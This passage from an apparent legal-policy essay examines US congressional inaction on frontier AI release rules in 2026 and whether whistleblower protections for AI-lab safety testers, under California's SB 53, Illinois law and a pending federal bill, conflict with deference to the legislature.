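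The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows what a congressional decision on the release in LawAI's example might look like. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as by giving someone help that isn't publicly available with a biological weapon. A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework that included how it decides whether to release a model with such a capability.

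Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody would use a model in an attack that killed 20,000 people, the expected toll would be 20 deaths. On the simplest reading of the definition, releasing the model would be acceptable if its expected benefits were worth more than 20 lives. Licensed private organisations would assess whether the very largest developers' safeguards met this standard.

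If Congress passed that definition together with a clause that stopped states from setting a stricter one, people who believe in democratic deference would have much of the evidence they need. Congress would have considered help with biological weapons, said how to weigh it, and left the decision about release with the developer, subject to those checks. ARI objects to the bill partly because it leaves that decision with the developer. But according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and it was still pending in early September, so it doesn't yet count as permission from Congress.

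The leading Senate negotiators were discussing a stricter proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though the senators had not agreed how much power it should have or who should run the tests. This draft, too, would override state AI laws.

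Cruz's part in those talks makes it harder to see federal inaction as a choice to leave companies free. He is Congress's best-known advocate of light-touch regulation, yet he was negotiating over a power to stop releases. He wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. So Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, had not settled on leaving things as they were on the same subject that LawAI's employee would be reporting.

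Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on that committee, was not in the negotiations. She released her own plan on October 7 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards, and would forbid the release of covered models until an independent audit confirmed that they complied. The plan contained no legislative text, and an aide told Roll Call that penalties would be worked out in later discussions (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). More proposals followed in November, from Trahan and from a bipartisan group of Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

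### Attention, choice, text and reliance

Applying the four questions from the court cases to Congress gives a fairly clear answer. Congress has plainly paid attention to the risk. Members have heard the warnings and written bills that name biological weapons, so they have considered this type of release, though not any one company's unpublished test results. But they did not always give the subject much time. On September 15, 2026, while the industry's warnings were being widely reported, several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

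Lawmakers have mostly not made a choice about the risks of frontier AI. Neither chamber of Congress has held a floor vote on whether a company may release a model with dangerous capabilities. The Senate's vote in July 2025 was about state laws. Committees have received bills that would forbid or restrict such releases, but referral is almost automatic and involves no judgment on a bill's merits. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced in September 2025. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

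No federal statute expressly permits the release. The nearest thing is the June 2026 order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement, but the order is not a statute, and a company that doesn't need a licence may still be doing something wrong. Existing federal statutes could count against the release in some circumstances. It is a crime to knowingly help someone develop a biological weapon, though a company that releases a model to everybody would probably lack the necessary knowledge. The Commerce Department has also already used export law to get models withdrawn.

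Reliance is the companies' strongest argument. They have spent enormous sums on the assumption that they may release what they build, and Congress has watched them do it. A sudden ban would be disruptive. But in 2026 frontier companies did not have the kind of settled, authoritative answer that Eskridge would protect. California's new law took effect in January, the federal government forced two models off the market in June, and the industry was asking Congress to override the states because it could not predict what the states would do next.

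### A choice, or a disagreement about how to regulate

The best case for treating federal inaction as a choice starts with the number of options Congress had. Members could pick from voluntary standards, published frameworks, outside audits, kill switches, federal testing and a power to block releases. They could also pass a law about AI when they agreed on one, as they did in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. If members considered every available safety rule and still preferred existing law, perhaps the sensible conclusion is that they judged each of those rules to be worse than no rule.

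That may be true of some members, including Speaker Johnson, who thought companies could police themselves. But a legislature can end up with no rule even when most of its members want one. Suppose 40 senators want a law that lets the government block dangerous releases and leaves states free to go further. Another 35 want a disclosure law that overrides state laws, and 25 want no new federal law. If each group votes only for its own plan, the first bill loses by 60 to 40 and the second by 65 to 35. The law stays the same, though 75 senators wanted a new law to regulate AI companies.

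Preemption makes it harder for the first two groups to compromise, because it gives each a reason to prefer no federal law to the other's version. For a senator who likes California's rules, a weak federal law that overrides them would be worse than none. Roll Call reported that Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. A federal law that leaves the states alone only adds another set of rules, which is no help to someone mainly worried about having fifty. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) made that argument against Cantwell's framework, saying that a federal statute was worth having only if it unified the rules and preempted the states.

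The same members' public statements support this explanation. On September 14, 2026, a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. They wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate the technology, but not about the need to act (quoted in CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Two days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year. Kennedy still wanted a law, and he planned to ask the Senate that same day to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent.

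Even supporters of a kill switch disagreed about who should control it. Kennedy would leave control to the companies, while Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order shutdowns. Their disagreement is poor evidence that Congress opposes having a kill switch.

It is fair to say that members of Congress who refused to compromise chose to live with the result, but that result includes the states' laws, so their choice does not show that they deliberately permitted the risk. A senator who votes against a federal bill because she wants to protect SB 53 has not decided to leave frontier companies unregulated. At most, the federal record supports the conclusion that Congress has so far left the question to the states and the president, who have given different answers.

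The European Union has rules that the United States lacks at the federal level. It was already drafting its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared and, according to CSIS, scrambled to change the text to cover generative models. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The company LawAI describes might therefore have a legal duty to address the biological risk of releasing a model in Paris but no comparable federal duty for releasing it in Chicago.

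### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to Associated Press counts cited in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The new majorities take over in January, when the old Congress's unpassed bills expire. Cantwell, who wants an audit before each release, could then return as chair of the Commerce Committee, replacing Cruz.

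Hashim (2026) thinks in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that safety legislation is now much more likely. But he thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, so the election result is weak evidence that the public rejected the old Congress's record on it. The morning after the election, he wrote that Democrats might have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even that would be too few to end a filibuster or override a veto without Republican votes. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump will keep his veto.

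If both chambers of Congress pass a bill that restricts dangerous releases and the president vetoes it, no federal statute will forbid such a release, even though both chambers voted to forbid it. California's legislature was in the same position in September 2024, after the governor vetoed its AI safety bill.

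## Whether protecting a warning overrides the legislature

Even if everyone should wait for the legislature to say which releases are acceptable, it isn't obvious who has to wait or what they may not do in the meantime. In LawAI's example, a believer in democratic deference might ask three people to defer: the judge who hears the fired tester's lawsuit, the legislator who drafts a law to protect the next tester, and the tester who has to decide whether to speak at all. The argument for deference is strongest for the judge and weakest for the legislator.

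### The judge, the legislator and the tester

A California judge who extended section 1102.5 to protect reports of a danger that breaks no law would be removing a limit that lawmakers wrote. SB 53 strengthens the case against doing so, because lawmakers included a whistleblower clause that covers lawful dangers and limited it to "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. If a company fires an engineer outside that group for reporting a lawful danger, a judge who invents a remedy may be restoring protection that the legislature removed.

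But SB 53 also gives the engineer's lawyer a statute on which to base a public policy, as *Gantt* required. The lawyer could argue that California now wants people to report catastrophic danger, and that firing anybody for doing so violates that policy. In FindLaw's text, the clause adds to the remedies under other state laws rather than replacing them. The judge would have to decide whether lawmakers meant to leave the engineer unprotected or only to reserve the clause's unusually strong remedies for a small group. Either way, the judge would be interpreting a text that lawmakers enacted.

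Illinois shows that a court can act before its legislature does without coming into conflict with it. *Illinois Whistleblower Law*, a guide by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists public-policy rulings going back to 1978. In one, *Palmateer v. International Harvester* (1981), the state's Supreme Court protected a man whose employer had fired him for telling the police about a colleague's suspected crime. The legislature later passed a whistleblower statute and has since extended it to reports of danger.

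Democratic deference gives a legislator no reason to vote against a statute protecting whistleblowers, because passing it would be the legislature's decision. A senator who voted no because Congress had not yet protected whistleblowers would be deferring to her own inaction. On that principle, no legislature could pass its first law on any subject. The senator may have good reasons to vote no, such as the cost to companies, but those are objections to the bill itself.

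The tester's position is different again, because the tester has no power to stop the release. A tester who sends the results to a senator is giving an elected lawmaker something to decide about, much as a neighbour in the town with the drone problem might write to the council and ask it to act. Secretly disabling the model would override both the company and the government, just as shooting down the drones with an air rifle would take over the council's job.

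The tester may have other reasons to keep quiet, such as a promise of confidentiality or doubts about whether the tests were sound. But confidentiality promises can also keep information from the legislature. Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) criticized AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging staff from disclosing information to the federal government, including Congress. It would be odd to ask the tester to withhold facts out of respect for Congress's judgment when Congress needs those facts to form a judgment.

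A defender could reply that most reports go to executive officials, who may act without asking Congress. That is a fair worry after June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to get two models withdrawn. But these officials are using powers that Congress gave them. If they exceed those powers, a company can challenge them in court, but the tester who supplied the facts has not exceeded any power.

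### Four laws that protect reports of danger

Legislatures have chosen danger-based protection several times. The table compares three laws in force with the main federal bill for AI workers.

| Law | What the employee must believe | Whom it protects | Would it protect the tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Reasonably, that the information is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Most federal employees | Only if the tester worked for the government |
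| Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended from 2025 | In good faith, that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | Employees in Illinois | Yes, if the job was in Illinois |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | With reasonable cause, that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Probably |
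| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Reasonably, that there was a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI | Employees and contractors, current and former | Probably, if Congress passed it |

All four also protect reports of lawbreaking, though the AI bill is limited to federal law.

Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read the words "substantial and specific" in the federal act to require a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that too few officers were patrolling a parkway and that accidents had increased. The government fired her. In 2008 a federal appeals court told the board hearing her case to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She won her job back in 2011. Like Catherine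 Coward in Georgia, Chambers complained about understaffing, but Chambers was covered by a statute that could protect her even if the understaffing was legal.

On those three factors, a government scientist who tested the model in LawAI's example would have a good claim. The harm would be extremely serious, and it could happen at any time after the release. The government might dispute that misuse was likely. But the scientist would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and the model's "extremely effective" help with a biological weapon is good evidence for that belief.

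Illinois lawmakers removed the illegality requirement for private employees. Until January 1, 2025, *740 ILCS 174/15* protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation of law. The new text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/15*, also protects reports of danger and requires only a "good faith belief". A tester whose concern was sincere but hard to justify might therefore be better protected in Illinois than under the federal act. The statute covers every industry, but few testers for frontier developers work in Illinois.

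SB 53 is written for the people who do this work, and its definitions are much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. The tester's results seem to fit this definition. The company's best answer would be that people could find substantially similar information from a source other than an AI model, because the definition excludes such information.

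Small changes to the example would defeat the claim. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that it is hard to calculate in advance how many people a new kind of risk might kill. A model that coached terrorists in using conventional explosives would not qualify either, because that isn't on the list. SB 53 also would not protect an outside contractor who ran the same tests, even though frontier companies often use contractors to probe their models for dangerous abilities.

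Early commentary can mislead on these points. LawAI's guide describes a draft with a threshold of 100 people and praises it for covering contractors and unpaid advisers. The enacted text lowered the threshold to 50 and dropped contractors. Ganz and Koch add, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, that lawmakers cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute.

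Section 1102.5 still protects employees who aren't "covered", and it now applies to more reports because SB 53 gave companies new legal duties. Any employee could report a violation of law if the company released the model in breach of its published framework or made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but an engineer who knew only that the model was dangerous would have no violation to report.

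The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a federal bill, avoids most of these limits. It covers dangers to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths and no list of ways the danger might come about. It protects reports made inside the company or to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. A worker who won a case could get the job back with double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract to take these rights away.

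The bill's weak point is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". If the company in LawAI's example had ignored the test results, the tester could easily say that it had failed to respond. But if it had added a filter that the tester thought anyone could get around in an afternoon, the company would say that the filter was an appropriate response. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, wants Congress to delete the phrase because it may force employees to prove two things instead of one and gives employers a ready defence. The tester would still need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, so the defence may be weaker than the group fears.

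Six senators, three from each party, introduced the bill in May 2025. It went to the labour committee and did not leave it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to POGO, the House passed its defence bill by 216 to 212 in July, but a vote of 50 to 46 failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, when the Senate still had only its committee's text. The whistleblower amendment had therefore not had the Senate floor vote its sponsors wanted. Their separate bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

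The senators who voted 50 to 46 were deciding whether to take up a defence bill. A future court would therefore be mistaken to treat the vote as evidence that Congress had considered protecting AI workers and declined.

### Whether protection is regulation

A believer in deference might still object that lawmakers who have left a kind of conduct unregulated should not burden it indirectly. Supporters of whistleblower laws answer that protecting whistleblowers isn't regulation at all. Bullock and Arnold write that the federal bill imposes no affirmative obligations on companies and doesn't keep them from bringing products to market. In LawAI's example, the company could receive the tester's warning, disagree with it, and release the model the same day, but it could not fire the tester for telling the government.

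This helps explain why some opponents of AI regulation have supported whistleblower bills. Jay Obernolte introduced the House version of the federal bill in 2025 while leading the effort to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Bullock and Arnold also report favourable reactions to SB 53, then a bill, from Dean Ball and from Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of them seems to have thought that protecting a warning committed lawmakers to banning what the warning was about.

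The claim is not quite true of SB 53, however. Its whistleblower clause requires every frontier developer to notify covered employees of their rights. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter. These are affirmative obligations, though modest ones for a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

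Even a bare ban on retaliation can be burdensome to obey. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Suppose the tester had also missed several deadlines, and the evidence showed a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired the tester for that alone. That would be enough for the company to win an ordinary civil case, but it would lose under SB 53. A cautious manager might keep a poor employee for months to avoid the lawsuit. A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

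Reports can also burden the conduct they describe. If a law stopped banks from firing staff who told the police which customers had lawfully bought guns, it would not forbid anyone to buy a gun, but gun owners would reasonably see it as a burden. Similarly, a report about a model that a company is free to release may bring the company questions from the attorney general, legal bills and alarmed customers. The company may also fear for its secrets. LawAI warns that too broad a law would let a company obtain a competitor's methods by hiring away one employee who knew them. Bommasani and colleagues accept that protection can impose burdens, at least when it is extended to contractors and other outsiders.

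The comparison with the bank works only if the law protects reports of everything the customers did. Few people would object to a law protecting a bank clerk who told the police that a customer had bought a gun and talked of shooting a neighbour. The danger-based statutes are closer to this narrower law. They don't protect an employee who dislikes a release or thinks AI companies are too powerful. The AI laws also limit who may receive a report, which addresses most of the worry about trade secrets. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a disclosure to a journalist.

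Protecting a warning is therefore better described as light regulation of employment than as no regulation. It is up to the legislature to weigh how much this protection should burden employers.

### Reopening a settled choice

Protecting a warning is harder to defend when someone with authority has actually decided to accept the risk. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals about a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled their missions on overnight flights to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought this was dangerous and told a reporter. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the agency reversed them within a day. It later found out that MacLean was the source and fired him.

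MacLean relied on the federal act's protection for reports of danger, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. The act excludes disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", and the agency's regulations had prohibited his, but the Court held that a regulation wasn't a "law". The government had warned that a ruling for MacLean would let individual employees endanger the public by revealing security plans. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the concern was legitimate, but that Congress or the president should address it. Deferring to the legislature favoured the whistleblower in this case because Congress had written the protection.

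Still, an opponent of danger-based protection could fairly cite the case, because officials had weighed a risk against a budget and one employee who disagreed got the decision changed. AI companies could face the same problem if Congress settled which releases are acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer might release a model with large enough benefits despite a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would contribute to 20,000 deaths. A tester who thought no benefit could justify such odds might report the release as a danger to the public, hoping officials would side with the tester against Congress.

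Whether that tester deserves protection depends on what the report contains. A tester who says only that one in a thousand is too high is repeating an opinion that Congress has already rejected. But if the tester reports unpublished tests that show a chance of one in fifty, the expected toll is 400 deaths instead of 20, and the release may fail the standard that Congress set. Reporting those tests helps to enforce the legislature's choice. A statute could separate the two cases by protecting reports of danger unless the employee knew that the company had disclosed the risk and a regulator had accepted it.

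The phrase that the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants to delete would help judges defer to Congress if there were a federal safety standard. A company that had met the standard could argue that it had "appropriately" responded to the danger, and a judge could respect the standard without second-guessing it. While no such standard exists, the word "appropriately" leaves the judge to decide what the company should have done, which supporters of deference want judges to avoid. They therefore have reason to prefer leaving the phrase out until Congress sets a standard and including it afterwards.

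### Protection in place of rules

Some supporters of whistleblower protection have the opposite worry, that it will regulate too little. Poppy Alexander testified for a Colorado bill to protect AI workers and represents Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research in 2021. In an article for Bloomberg Tax, Alexander argued that lawmakers were turning to whistleblowers instead of regulating the technology. She called this a "protection-as-regulation model" and feared that it would leave individual employees as the only obstacle to an industry that had spent more than $100 billion building its products quickly. Congress might also feel less pressure to write rules once it could point to a whistleblower law.

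If she is right, protecting whistleblowers could prolong the legislative inaction it was meant to end. A senator who doesn't want to vote on dangerous releases could vote for Grassley's whistleblower bill and tell voters that Congress had dealt with AI safety. Obernolte's positions in 2025 show how this might have happened. He supported both the whistleblower bill and a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. Had Congress passed both, employees would have been free to report dangers that hardly any official had the power to stop.

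Ganz and Koch make a similar complaint about California, where lawmakers did pass rules. SB 53 requires companies to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to report the specifics of a risk from a released model until it has done harm. An employee who wants the state to know sooner has to risk their career. Ganz and Koch hope that the state's Office of Emergency Services will require companies to give more detail in their reports, so that fewer employees have to come forward.

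But lawmakers can enact protection alongside rules, as they did in SB 53, and the rules give employees more to report. Finance is much more heavily regulated than AI, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. Alexander herself wants both. Her objection is a good reason for lawmakers to go beyond protection, but not to withhold it, since an unprotected tester would face the same industry with less help.

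A confidential report can also help lawmakers legislate on a risk they have not yet addressed, which is why the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes whistleblower laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority". Bommasani and colleagues note that learning how developers handle safety helps a government tell whether it needs further rules. From 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature a yearly anonymised summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. But a report is useful only if the office that receives it can understand it and act on it. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) warned that without a clear procedure for handling reports, officials might underuse or ignore critical information. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little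 or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, though they don't give the number of respondents. California's attorney general has since begun hiring an AI expert, but LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats an agency with the power to act as no less important than the protection itself, and only a legislature can create such an agency.
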